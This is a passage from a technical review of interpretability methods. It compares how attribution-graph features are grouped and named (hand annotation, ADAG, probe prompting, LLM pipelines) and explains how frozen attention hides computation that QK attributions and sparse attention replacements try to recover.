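|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised (ADAG) | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, normalised | 0.25 / 0.40 | −0.10 / 0.14 | 1.3% / 0.5% |
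| Harmonic mean, unnormalised | 1.91 / 3.05 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 1.3% / 11.7% |
| Ordinary mean, unnormalised | 1.79 / 2.04 | 0.09 / 0.27 | 0.5% / 5.2% |
| k-means | 2.97 / 4.16 | −0.06 / 0.02 | 14.4% / 10.3% |
| Ward's method | 3.28 / 5.18 | −0.08 / −0.05 | 14.6% / 12.4% |
| Spectral clustering on raw profiles | 3.81 / 7.12 | −0.17 / −0.18 | 20.2% / 22.5% |

With k-means at 16 groups, 14.4% of the pairs within groups have opposite signs, which is only a modest improvement on the roughly 20% we would expect with no grouping. We can estimate that baseline from the table's result for spectral clustering on raw profiles with 16 groups. If v is the size imbalance and k is the number of groups, the share of all pairs that end up in the same group is roughly (v² + 1) / k. For this method, that is (3.81² + 1) / 16, or about 97%. Nearly all the neurons are in one group, so the method's 20.2% of opposite-sign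 pairs must be close to the figure for no grouping.

ADAG has almost no opposite-sign pairs, but its silhouette scores are low. A neuron with a score of 0.07 is only about 8% farther from the nearest other group than from its own, and a score of 0.19 raises that to only about 23%. Arora and colleagues describe the groups as cohesive, which seems generous. The scores suggest that the neurons don't form clearly separate clumps, and that the algorithm has to draw many of its boundaries where the neurons vary fairly continuously.

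The best method also depends on the measure. At 16 groups, the ordinary mean with normalisation gives the most even sizes, but its silhouette score is negative. At 64 groups, the ordinary mean without normalisation has the highest silhouette score, 0.27, but 5.2% of its pairs have opposite signs and its group sizes are very uneven. With the harmonic mean at 64 groups, dropping the normalisation raises the share of opposite-sign pairs from 0.0% to 11.7% and makes the sizes far more uneven, yet the silhouette score rises slightly, from 0.19 to 0.20. Choosing between these two versions by silhouette score alone would favour the one without normalisation, which is worse for most purposes.

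ADAG's choice makes sense if the aim is to steer groups of neurons. But its low rate of opposite-sign pairs mainly shows that the built-in penalty works. None of the three measures tests whether a group corresponds to a single step in the model's computation.

### Grouping by responses to test prompts

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) group features by how they respond to short test prompts, or probes. They use Gemma-2-2B with a public cross-layer transcoder. A language model lists the original prompt's main concepts and writes four or five probes about them in a similar style. Those for the Dallas prompt include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The pipeline measures the graph's more influential features on every probe, recording where each feature is most active and how concentrated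 its activity is. A short summary of these measurements is the feature's signature.

The probes help because a feature's role can be ambiguous on a single prompt. In the original Dallas prompt, one feature in layer 20 is active only on the word "is", so it could be detecting "is" or preparing the next word. On the probes, it was also active on "as" and "the", and its strongest response by far was on "the" just before "capital". It evidently isn't a detector for "is", and the pipeline names it "Say (capital)".

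The pipeline then maps each signature to one of four roles by checking fixed rules in order and using the first that fits.

| Role | Main condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on the same token in at least 80% of probes, with no other peak token | A feature for "iPhone" |
| Say X | Peaks on function words such as "is" or "the", in layer 7 or later | "Say (founder)" |
| Relationship | Activity spread over much of the probe | A feature active on "capital", "state" and the words around them |
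| Concept | Peaks on several related content words | A feature for "Edward", "Hopper" and "Nighthawks" |

For the relationship role, the pipeline scores a feature on each probe by subtracting its average activation from its peak and dividing by the peak. A feature with a peak of 10 and an average of 6 scores 0.4. If the median score over the probes is below 0.45, the pipeline counts the feature's activity as spread out. The last rule also covers any remaining features in the earliest layers, which the pipeline treats as dictionary features. The pipeline excludes features that fit no rule.

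Next, the program names each feature. It names dictionary and concept features after the content word on which they are most active. It names a "say X" feature after a content word no more than seven tokens away, and the function word determines the direction of the search. From "is", for example, the program searches forward. Features with the same role and name form a supernode if that role and name hold on at least 60% of the probes.

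The rules are easy to audit because a researcher can trace a feature in an unexpected group to the exact threshold that put it there, which is much harder with the eigenvectors in ADAG. But the thresholds are less principled, since Birardi and Paulo refined them by hand on a few pilot graphs.

Birardi and Paulo also checked whether the four roles match natural clusters in the signatures of about 8,000 features. Three statistical criteria gave 8, 10 and 13 clusters rather than four. The adjusted Rand index is 1 if two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree only by chance. It was 0.51 between the roles and an automatic division into four clusters, and 0.62 for a division into ten. For individual subject areas, the index with four clusters ranged from 0.24 for paintings to 0.60 for products. The dictionary role also split into two separate regions, probably because it includes the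 leftover features from the early layers. Birardi and Paulo conclude that the roles are a deliberately coarse version of a finer structure.

Their appendix reports that moving each threshold by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of the features, although the paper's limitations section says that they did not run a formal test of this kind. Even if the thresholds are stable, they may be in the wrong places. The tests also cover only the roles. The signatures behind the roles record how consistently a feature peaks on a word but not which word, so the tests can't show whether the features named "Texas" belong together.

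### Which mistakes does each method invite?

Hand grouping and probe prompting produce very different results on the same graph. For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo started from 1,182 features. Their probe-prompting pipeline placed 458 of them in eight supernodes, while a human annotator on Neuronpedia had placed 21 in five. About 53% of the influence from the input tokens to the output passes through the automatically grouped features, compared with 30% for the human version. But this score depends only on which features are included. Shuffling the 458 features among the eight supernodes at random would leave it unchanged, so the higher score doesn't show that the automatic grouping is better. Both groupings did about equally well when the researchers used them to steer the model.

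The human annotator kept fewer than 2% of the features. A selection that small is readable, but it lets the annotator's expectations strongly influence what the reader sees. The annotator can leave out a feature that doesn't fit their explanation, and the reader can't tell from the diagram that it is missing.

ADAG considers every neuron that passes its threshold, but it can merge successive steps of a computation. Suppose a path runs from the token "Dallas" to a Dallas neuron, then to a Texas neuron, and finally to the output "Austin". Both neurons' activation traces back entirely to the token "Dallas", and both push towards "Austin", so their profiles are the same and ADAG is likely to group them. This grouping is harmless by the test in the previous section, because it creates no false path, but it removes the step from Dallas to Texas, which the Dallas example is meant to show.

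This may have happened in practice. One of ADAG's groups for this question is labeled "Dallas Texas", whereas the hand-made analysis of the same model has separate "Dallas" and "Texas" groups. Arora and colleagues don't report how the members overlap, so the label is only suggestive.

ADAG can also separate neurons that do the same job. If a model uses one neuron to output "during" on some prompts and a different one on others, the two may never pass the threshold on the same prompt. Their similarity is then zero even though they do the same job, and they will probably end up in different groups unless other neurons link them. Averaging over many prompts therefore doesn't fully undo feature splitting.

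Probe prompting would usually separate a Dallas feature from a Texas feature, because they peak on different words. But it can group features that have opposite effects, because a signature records only when a feature is active, not what it does next. If one "Texas" feature promotes "Austin" and another suppresses it, the two can have the same role and name, and the pipeline will then put them in the same group. The estimate above suggests that roughly a fifth of neuron pairs in Llama oppose each other on the capitals questions, so such cases may not be rare, although transcoder features in Gemma could behave differently. A language model that groups features by their descriptions can make a similar mistake when the descriptions leave out the features' effects.

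The probes can also miss differences in what activates a feature. In the previous section's example, the Texan-law feature responds to "statute" and the Texan-cities feature responds to "Dallas". But if none of the four or five probes mentions the law, both features might peak on "Texas" every time. They would then share a box, and the diagram would contain the false path from "statute" to "say Austin".

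## Can a coherent group carry the wrong name?

Features can belong together and still have a misleading name. The three "Digital" features in the acronym example respond to the same word and promote the same later nodes, so grouping them makes sense. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate them might name the group "digital technology", which would fit every member. But the model answers "DAG" because the word starts with a D, and a reader relying on that name would look for an explanation involving computers.

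Therefore, even if the members do the same job, the name may not describe that job on this prompt. The name is often harder to check, because most of the evidence for it comes from other texts.

### Where names come from

Ameisen and colleagues name features by hand. They sometimes start from automatic labels but generally find human ones more reliable. The easiest features to name are early ones that respond to particular words and late ones that promote particular words. To name the more abstract features in the middle layers, they may also look at each feature's connections to other features. That is sensible, but it makes the finished diagram weaker evidence. If an annotator names an unclear feature "Texas" because it gets input from "Dallas" and promotes "say Austin", then the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin is partly an assumption.

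Patel and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5 mini, to name the features. For each feature, it receives five texts with the activating words highlighted, plus the tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses. They tell it to rely mainly on the texts, because the promoted tokens can be noisy. If the highlighted words carry meaning, like "Dallas", the label is the concept. If they are words like "in" or "the" that regularly come just before a concept, the label is "say" plus the concept.

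The pipeline labels features using texts from a general collection, so a label describes what the feature usually does. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, it labelled one feature "capital (economics)" because the feature fires in texts about loans and capital markets. That label fits those texts, but the prompt is about a capital city. It labelled another feature "say 'governor'" because the feature fires on the names of states and promotes that word. In this prompt, the first feature probably just detects the word "capital", and the second probably detects that the topic is a US state. The pipeline partly allows for this by merging groups based on the wrong sense of a word into a single group with a name like "capital (general)". Merging removes the misleading name but doesn't establish what the features do.

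### Evidence that is too local

Arora and colleagues call a related problem locality bias. A highlighted snippet shows where a feature fires, but the cause may be a word much earlier in the text. The list of promoted tokens is also incomplete, because it covers only the feature's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later features or at later positions.

One test on Llama's neurons traced each neuron's 20 strongest activations back to the words that caused them. The eight preceding tokens were enough to account for the activations only in the first three layers. Neurons can also affect predictions at later positions. In a second test, on 100 web documents, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to the correct next token was at an earlier position more than half the time. Transcoder features may be more local than neurons, but attention can carry information to and from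 them in the same way.

Testing a feature on several prompts helps check its name, but may not show whether the name is right. For example, the layer-20 feature that Birardi and Paulo's pipeline named "Say (capital)" responded most strongly, at about 63, on "the" just before "capital", which fits the name.

But the feature also activated at about 26 on "is" in "The capital city of Texas is Austin", where the next word is the name of a capital, not the word "capital". "Say a capital" might therefore be a better name, and it would suit the Dallas prompt, which the model completes with "Austin". The pipeline has no good way to choose between these names, because it infers what a feature promotes from the words nearby and doesn't measure the feature's effect on the output before naming it.

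### Wrong names in arithmetic

Addition features should be the easiest to name correctly, since researchers can plot each feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For "36+59", Ameisen and colleagues found features in Haiku that they label "_6 + _9", meaning that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. These features directly promote answers ending in 5. Anyone who saw only the promoted answers and a few of the sums that activate these features could easily mislabel them "sum ends in 5".

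The full plot rules out the name "sum ends in 5", because a "_6 + _9" feature doesn't fire on 32 + 43, whose sum also ends in 5. The model uses these features as a lookup step, and they feed other features that do represent the last digit of the sum. An annotator who used the wrong name would probably merge the two steps.

Ameisen and colleagues also give a short argument that a feature can't represent a sum in general if it reads only from the two numbers being added. Each number makes its own contribution to the feature's input, and the feature fires if the total is above a threshold. For single digits, this means that

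input(6, 9) + input(2, 3) = input(6, 3) + input(2, 9)

because both sides add up the same four contributions. If the feature fires on 6 + 9 and on 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above the threshold, so at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also fire on 6 + 3 or 2 + 9, and neither of those sums ends in 5. An annotator can therefore reject the name "sum ends in 5" for any feature that takes its input only from the two numbers, without testing it on a single sum.

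Automatic names can be wrong even when all 10,000 sums are available. Arora and colleagues used the whole set to sort Llama's neurons into 256 groups, then examined 18 + 24. They named one group "sums near 42", but their plot shows it is active for sums near 40 and near 140.

Another group in the same graph is named "first operand 86", although neither number in the sum is 86. Switching it off lowered the probability of the correct answer, 42, to 81.6%, whereas switching off most of the other groups left it above 90%. Doubling the group's activation raised the probability to 97.3%. The group evidently helps with this sum, but its name doesn't describe how. The name may instead describe the sums on which the group is most active. The effects are modest, and switching off or doubling any one group never changed the model's top answer.

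### Scoring a name by what it predicts

Arora and colleagues score each description by how well it predicts a group's behaviour. One language model is shown which words in the prompts drive the group and writes a description. A second model is given only the prompts and the description, and predicts how strongly each word drives the group. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the true values, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for a useless description. They use the same method for the group's effects on the possible next tokens.

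They compared the language model's descriptions with an expert's on eight hand-made groups for the Dallas question.

| What the description covers | Expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, average of eight groups | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Outputs, average of eight groups | 0.648 | 0.812 |
| Inputs to "say Austin" | 0.665 | 0.437 |
| Outputs of "state" | 0.477 | 0.810 |

The language model did about as well as the expert on inputs and much better on outputs. But each of its scores is the best of 20 attempts, which gives it an advantage. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions from them, so an expert could lose points by phrasing a correct description in a way that Haiku reads differently.

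The scores also apply to the full descriptions, but the diagram shows a name of one to three words that another model writes from them. This naming step seems unreliable. The paper contains two lists of names for the state capitals groups, and they often differ. Group 36 is "Los Angeles California" in one and "state tokens" in the other. Arora and colleagues don't explain the difference. The groups are probably the same in both lists, because many of the other names match in substance, such as "Hawaii Hilo" and "Hawaii Honolulu" for group 30.

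Steering can reveal a more serious mismatch. Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt in which a hurried user asks Llama which pill to take. The model gave harmful advice in 28% of its replies. The table shows the rate when they switched off or doubled three of the groups.

| Name of group | Harmful replies, switched off | Harmful replies, doubled |
|---|---|---|
| "pills safety redirect" | 88% | 20% |
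| "safety refusal trigger" | 28% | 66% |
| "medication safety deflection" | 0% | 38% |

The first group behaves as its name suggests. The second is named as a trigger for refusals, so doubling it should have produced fewer harmful replies, but it produced more. The third group's name also looks wrong, because removing the group made the harmful replies disappear. Each figure comes from only 50 replies, with a reported uncertainty of up to six percentage points. Doubling the second group also made about a quarter of the replies incoherent.

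The mismatch may arise because the names are based on each group's effect on the first token of the reply, while the harm depends on all the tokens after it. A group could promote a cautious opening and still make bad advice more likely later.

### Letting a language model annotate the whole graph

Patel and colleagues ask how much the simplest form of automation can do. GPT-5 mini describes every feature, then sorts the descriptions into supernodes in three phases.

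1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 features with the most influence on the output, then proposes and names groups. It can leave irrelevant features ungrouped.
2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50 and assigns each to an existing group, to a new one if really necessary, or to none.
3. It reviews the result, merges groups that mean the same thing, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

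In every phase, GPT-5 mini also receives the original prompt and the model's three most likely next tokens. These help it judge relevance, but they also give it the question and probably the answer, so it could infer on its own that "Texas" should be in the diagram. The instructions require names to come from the feature descriptions, which should limit this problem. Under the same instructions, GPT-5 mini must drop groups with no clear connection to the prompt's "reasoning chain", so it may drop a group that doesn't fit the expected explanation.

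The researchers compared the results with 15 hand-annotated graphs, on prompts ranging from "Mexico:peso :: Europe:" to "The keys on the cabinet". They used two tests, both judged by a language model. In feature detection, the judge is given a description of a group and ten feature descriptions, and must pick the one feature that belongs. In text detection, it is given ten snippets and must pick the five that activate the group's features. The wrong options come from ungrouped features in the same graph.

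| Grouping | Features per group | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, top 100 features | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Pipeline, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

The pipeline easily beats random groups, and two other judge models gave similar results. Its lead over the human annotators is less convincing because it appears in feature detection, where the judge matches descriptions, and the pipeline forms its groups from descriptions. A person may group features by their connections instead, which this test doesn't measure. On text detection, the pipeline and the annotators score almost the same.

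The 93.4% for all features may also be partly due to easier wrong options. When the pipeline has sorted the whole graph, the ungrouped features are mostly ones it classified as irrelevant. But a human annotator leaves out hundreds of features, probably including some that would fit the groups well.

The pipeline did even better on the capitals task. The researchers wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries, and looked for a supernode named after the intermediate state or country. They found one in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the right features were in the graph but the pipeline had not grouped them, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no such features. Suppressing these supernodes generally lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling them generally raised it, whether or not the model had originally given the right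 answer.

The steering check is good evidence that the supernodes matter, but weaker evidence that their names are correct. Suppressing a group of Dallas features, or of features that directly promote "Austin", should also make "Austin" less likely. The count of 97 has a similar weakness, because a group named "say Texas" would pass just as easily as one named "Texas", even though the pipeline's instructions treat these as different roles.

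The results also depend on whether the pipeline is naming transcoder features or raw neurons. On the same 100 prompts, it placed 60% of the features in supernodes but only 22% of the neurons. For a prompt about Burlington, it found a "Vermont" group among the features but none among the neurons. Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons don't have a clean concept to name.

They also annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia and had another language model pick out the most interesting. They reviewed ten by hand and found two worth reporting. In one, Gemma continues "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features about rivers are active although the text never mentions water. The model's next words are "of the Flathead River", so Patel and colleagues suggest that it was planning ahead. "River" may well be an accurate name, but it doesn't show that the model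 was planning, and they don't report an experiment on this graph to test that. The features might respond to phrases that often occur near the names of rivers.

### What a high detection score leaves out

The pipeline did much worse on arithmetic. Patel and colleagues ran it on about 200 addition problems, hoping to recover the separate paths that earlier work had found for a sum's last digit and its rough size. Only 12 of the 1,885 supernodes (under 1%) had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. About 65% were named for visible tokens, such as "plus sign", and 29% for outputting some number. Others had vague names, such as "year digits", which is understandable because numbers in ordinary text are often dates or prices.

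Yet on 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is internally coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure. For example, "plus sign" can describe a group very well without explaining how the model adds.

The labels may be only part of the problem. The separate paths are best known from Haiku, which gave the whole sum "95" in one step as its answer to 36 + 59. In the two graphs that Patel and colleagues show, Gemma predicts one digit at a time, so the graph for 114 + 405 covers only the first digit of 519. The last digits matter for that prediction only if they affect a carry, so the last-digit path may be weak or absent.

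But even if every name were specific, these tests couldn't show that it was causally right, because they compare a name with the texts that activate the features, not with the features' effects. Suppose we reversed the sign of everything that the features in a "Texas" group write, and changed nothing else. The features would still fire on the same texts in the collection, so the name would get the same text detection score, but a group that used to promote "Austin" would now suppress it.

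Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) raise a broader concern in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Sparse autoencoders are closely related to transcoders, but they reconstruct a model's activations at one point instead of predicting an MLP's output from its input. According to Birardi and Paulo's summary of the finding, automated interpretability scores can be similar for trained models and for models with random weights. A model with random weights has learned nothing about Texas or its capital, but it still processes different words differently, so a feature could fire reliably on "Dallas" and receive an accurate label.

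Patel and colleagues' random groups don't address this concern because they consist of features from a trained model. Running the same tests on a model with random weights would show how much of the score depends on what the model has learned.

A better way to test a name is to find an input for which it and its closest rival lead to different predictions. Birardi and Paulo propose something similar for future work, using probes that differ from the original prompt only in a concept the model might confuse. The single problem 32 + 43 can distinguish "_6 + _9" from "sum ends in 5", because its sum ends in 5 but the numbers being added don't end in 6 and 9.

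## What is missing when attention decides the answer?

The checks described so far take the attribution graph as given. If the graph leaves out the step that decided the answer, grouping and naming the nodes better can't recover it. Freezing the attention patterns can cause this, because the graph then can't show why the model attended to one token rather than another.

### What a frozen attention head leaves out

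Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. In each head, the QK circuit (for "query" and "key") determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit ("output" and "value") determines what it copies from there.

When a head updates position q, its QK circuit first gives a score to q itself and to every earlier position k:

score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

Here x_q and x_k are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, and W_QK is a table of learned weights. (We leave out a constant scaling factor.) The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving shares that add up to 1. Scores of 3, 1 and 1 become shares of about 79%, 11% and 11%. The OV circuit transforms the vector at each position, and the head adds up the results, weighted by these shares.

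Freezing attention keeps the OV circuit but turns every attention share into a constant. An edge that runs through this head might contain the factor 0.79, but the graph doesn't show what produced the score of 3. Ameisen and colleagues accept this to keep the graph linear. Attention is nonlinear because the score multiplies features at one position by features at another, and softmax makes each share depend on all the scores.

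Freezing attention patterns is still common, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also treats them as constants. Better transcoders don't recover the missing attention computation, because they imitate only the MLPs. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a new transcoder design raised the average replacement score by 0.04 over a per-layer baseline. But that score is the share of influence that comes from input tokens rather than error nodes, and freezing attention creates no error nodes. A graph could therefore have a perfect replacement score of 1 and still omit the reason for the answer.

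### Three answers without a reason

Ameisen and colleagues report that this gap makes their graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to "say Sally" features and to the output. These edges trace the answer to the earlier "Sally", but "visiting" also appeared earlier, and the graph doesn't show why the model chose "Sally" instead.

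Researchers already understood this behaviour in much smaller models, where it depends on an induction head. One head copies "the last token was 'Aunt'" onto "Sally". When "Aunt" appears again, the induction head attends to the position after the first "Aunt" and copies the name there. The key step, matching the two occurrences of "Aunt", happens entirely in the QK circuit. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method may be worse than earlier ones on this prompt.

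The missing step is harder to guess when the question is multiple choice. Given the question of what year World War II ended and the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answers "B". The graph traces the answer to a feature that responds to the token "B" and the tokens after "(B)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

By manual investigation, the researchers found three features that seem to be active on the correct option, and they formed a hypothesis about the rest. They were careful to separate the two:

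| Claim | Evidence in March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Attention controls which option the model chooses | Shown: freezing attention locks the answer |
| The "correct answer" features affect the choice | Shown: activating them on option C makes the model answer "C" |
| These features attract attention by acting on the key side of some heads | Conjecture |
| A "need answer" feature at the end of the prompt acts on the query side | Conjecture, including whether such a feature exists |
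| One particular head does this, and does it in general | Unknown |

They also mention that the model might instead tag "B" and "1945" as belonging together and then attend directly to "B". The steering result fits both explanations, because either way the model has to mark one option as correct.

The third case is easier to overlook because the graph looks fairly complete. On "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the graph has paths to "DAG" from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", while "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that "National" mainly affects attention patterns. For example, it might help the model work out that the N is already written and that "Digital" comes next. But "National" may instead have little left to contribute because the N is already there. Their interventions on this prompt hold the attention patterns at their original values,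 so they can't distinguish these explanations.

### Why grouping can't fill the gap

An invented example shows how an important feature can almost vanish. Suppose a head at the end of the multiple-choice question attends to the three years, and each year's position also holds the letter of its option. The attention scores are 1 for 1776, 3 for 1945 and 1 for 1865. A letter that received all of the head's attention would add 10 to its own logit. With these scores, the head adds 7.9 to the logit for "B" and about 1.1 each to those for "A" and "C".

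Suppose also that a "correct answer" feature on 1945 supplies 2 of the 3 points in 1945's attention score and directly adds 0.1 to the logit of "B". The graph includes only the direct effect on the logit. That effect is about 1% of the input to "B" (0.1 out of 8.0), so pruning would probably remove the feature. But without the feature, all three scores would be 1, each letter would get 3.3, and the model would no longer favor "B".

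If the feature survives pruning, its edges still misrepresent its role. An annotator who groups features by their effects could put it in a "say B" group because of that 0.1. Arora and colleagues' ADAG has the same problem because it blocks gradients through queries and keys. If a neuron acts mainly through attention but still passes ADAG's threshold, its small remaining effect determines its whole output profile.

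Grouping by descriptions might do better, since a language model could well describe the feature as "correct answer". But Patel and colleagues' pipeline starts from a pruned graph, which may no longer contain the feature. Even if the feature is still there, the resulting box would have no strong arrow to anything, and a reader would reasonably conclude that it doesn't matter.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

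The gap is not a fundamental one, because an attention score has a simple structure. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use it to explain why a head attends where it does. They start by writing the residual stream at each position as a sum of features:

x = Σ a_i v_i + b + ε

Here a_i is the activation of feature i, v_i is the vector it stands for, b is a constant called the bias, and ε is whatever the features fail to capture. The features come from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream. If we substitute this sum for both vectors in the formula for the score and multiply out, we get

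score(q, k) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms with b or ε

where i runs over the features at the query position and j over those at the key position. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, and together the terms add up to the exact score. Kamath and colleagues call them QK attributions.

We can illustrate this with invented numbers for the Aunt Sally prompt. The query position is the second "Aunt", where an "Aunt" feature has an activation of 2, and we count the bias as a feature with an activation of 1. The key position is "Sally", where "name of an aunt or uncle" has an activation of 3 and "first name" has an activation of 2.

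| | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle" (3) | Key: "first name" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Aunt" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Query: bias (1) | 1 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 |

A single pair of features contributes 3.0 of the total score of 4.0. Removing either feature would remove that whole contribution, so we can't divide it between them in any obvious way. If we credit each feature with every pair it belongs to, "Aunt" gets 3.4 and "name of an aunt or uncle" gets 3.0, which add up to more than the total score.

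The number of pairs also grows quickly. With 200 active features at each position, one head has 40,000 pairs for a single pair of positions, so researchers list only the largest. The formula as written covers only what is in the residual stream, but many models also rotate queries and keys according to their positions in the text, which makes W_QK depend on the distance between those positions.

### Which heads carry an edge?

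An attention score is only useful to a reader who knows which heads matter for the edge in question. Kamath and colleagues therefore compute head loadings, which divide each edge among the heads that carry it. For a source feature s at position p_s and a target feature t at position p_t in the next layer, the loading of head h is

a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × share_h(p_s, p_t)

where O_h and V_h are the head's OV weights and the last factor is the share of attention that the head gives to p_s from p_t. The rest of the edge runs through the MLP or straight along the residual stream.

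This calculation is impractical with transcoders because two transcoder features can be many layers apart, so an edge between them can pass through a chain of heads. If each layer has 30 heads and a path can also skip the layer, there are 31 ways through one layer and almost 30,000 through three. Placing autoencoder features at every layer avoids the problem by limiting each edge to one layer of heads.

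The drawback of autoencoders is that they leave the MLPs in place, so attributions through an MLP are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt studied. Kamath and colleagues also tried two alternatives that model the attention layers with features, but errors built up across the layers until error nodes dominated the attributions. They therefore chose the nonlinear version.

### What the pairs revealed

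On the Aunt Sally prompt, a small set of heads carries the edges from "Sally" to "say Sally". Their QK attributions suggest that they favour names, especially those of aunts and uncles. An earlier set of heads marks "Sally" as an aunt's name, mainly by pairing a "first name" feature on "Sally" with a feature on "Aunt" for titles that precede names. This mechanism is close to the textbook induction head, but it matches partly on the meaning of "Aunt" and not just on the repeated token.

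To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from "Sally", but only from the input to the QK circuits of between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. The OV circuits could still copy "Sally". The model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is strong evidence that the features matter because they direct attention. The researchers left the role of position for later work, so it is still unclear how the model chooses between several aunts in the same text.

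The results for the World War II question support much of the earlier conjecture. The heads that carry the edges to "B" favour positions with "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when features at the end of the prompt indicate that a multiple-choice answer is due. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C, again on the key side, changed the model's answer accordingly. But the results don't fully explain how the model uses its knowledge of the war to identify the correct option. Features for 1945 as the end of the war and "end of World War 2" features from the question seem to activate the "correct answer" features together, but error nodes obscure how the information reaches them.

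A new example gives the clearest warning for anyone who groups features. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the question says red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of a banana and compares it with the colour in the question, as they had expected. In both cases, fairly generic features on "banana" had strong edges to the features that led to the answer, even though these later features represented a plausible property for yellow and a discordant statement for red.

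The difference was in which heads carried the edges. A set the researchers call concordance heads carries them when the colour fits, and a set of discordance heads carries them when it doesn't. Pairs of "yellow" and "banana" features raise the scores of the concordance heads and lower those of the discordance heads, and pairs of "red" and "banana" features do the opposite. Replacing one "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

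For both prompts, an ordinary supernode diagram would show an arrow from "banana" to a judgement about the statement, but it would not explain why the judgements differ. An annotator would probably assume that the model looks up the colour and compares, which seems to be wrong for this prompt.

### Why a score doesn't fully explain a pattern

QK attributions explain scores, but what a head copies depends on shares, and each position's share depends on the scores at every position. In the earlier example, 1945 had a score of 3 and a share of 79%. If the scores of the other two years fell from 1 to −1, its share would rise to 96% with no change in its own score or in the pairs behind it. The lower scores at positions that received little attention would then explain the rise. Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions for those positions too, including negative attributions, but they have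 no automatic way to find the positions that matter.

Competition between attention scores can also hide the effect of removing one of them. Suppose "Sally" occurs twice and a head gives each occurrence half of its attention. If we lower the score of one, its share moves to the other, and the head copies "Sally" just as strongly. Testing the two one at a time would suggest that neither matters. *GIM* (2025) calls this a form of self-repair within attention, and argues that it leads ordinary ablations and gradients to underestimate the effect of every component that contributes to the scores. Its method changes how gradients pass through attention to account for this, and it made explanations more faithful on several small models.

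Explanations from single prompts may also fail to generalise. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for studying what a head does across a large body of text. One head in Haiku connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The QK attributions pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits after it, which suggests that the head handles all years from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that neither the attributions nor the attention patterns had revealed.

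Luger and colleagues also re-examined a head involved in multiple-choice questions. None of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to help the model repeat relevant earlier content in dialogue, sentiment classification and tests, though they aren't sure that this is a single behaviour. A label like "correct answer head" would therefore have the same weakness as a feature name that fits only one prompt.

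The token a head attends to can also mislead. In a text about a trip to Zambia, another head attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "a real laugh". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia onto "a" from the name of a Zambian charity, and the later head responds when one place doesn't fit with another. Changing "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia" cut the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. Without knowing this, an annotator might well discard the attention to "a" as noise.

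### Replacing the attention layers as well

A more ambitious repair is to imitate the attention layers with sparse features, as transcoders do for MLPs. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has done this with Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which it combines with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. Neuronpedia can now generate attribution graphs with these models for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, according to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026). Attention features appear as triangular nodes next to the circular transcoder features. For each triangle, the site lists the pairs of features that contribute most to where it attends, along with each feature's total contribution over all its pairs.

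Separate attention features should help when one head does several jobs. The head that joins the parts of years, for example, also joins the parts of long words and links each newline to an earlier one. If each job had its own node, an annotator could leave out the irrelevant nodes. Ameisen and colleagues also raised the opposite problem, that one job may be spread over several heads. Studying each head separately could then mislead.

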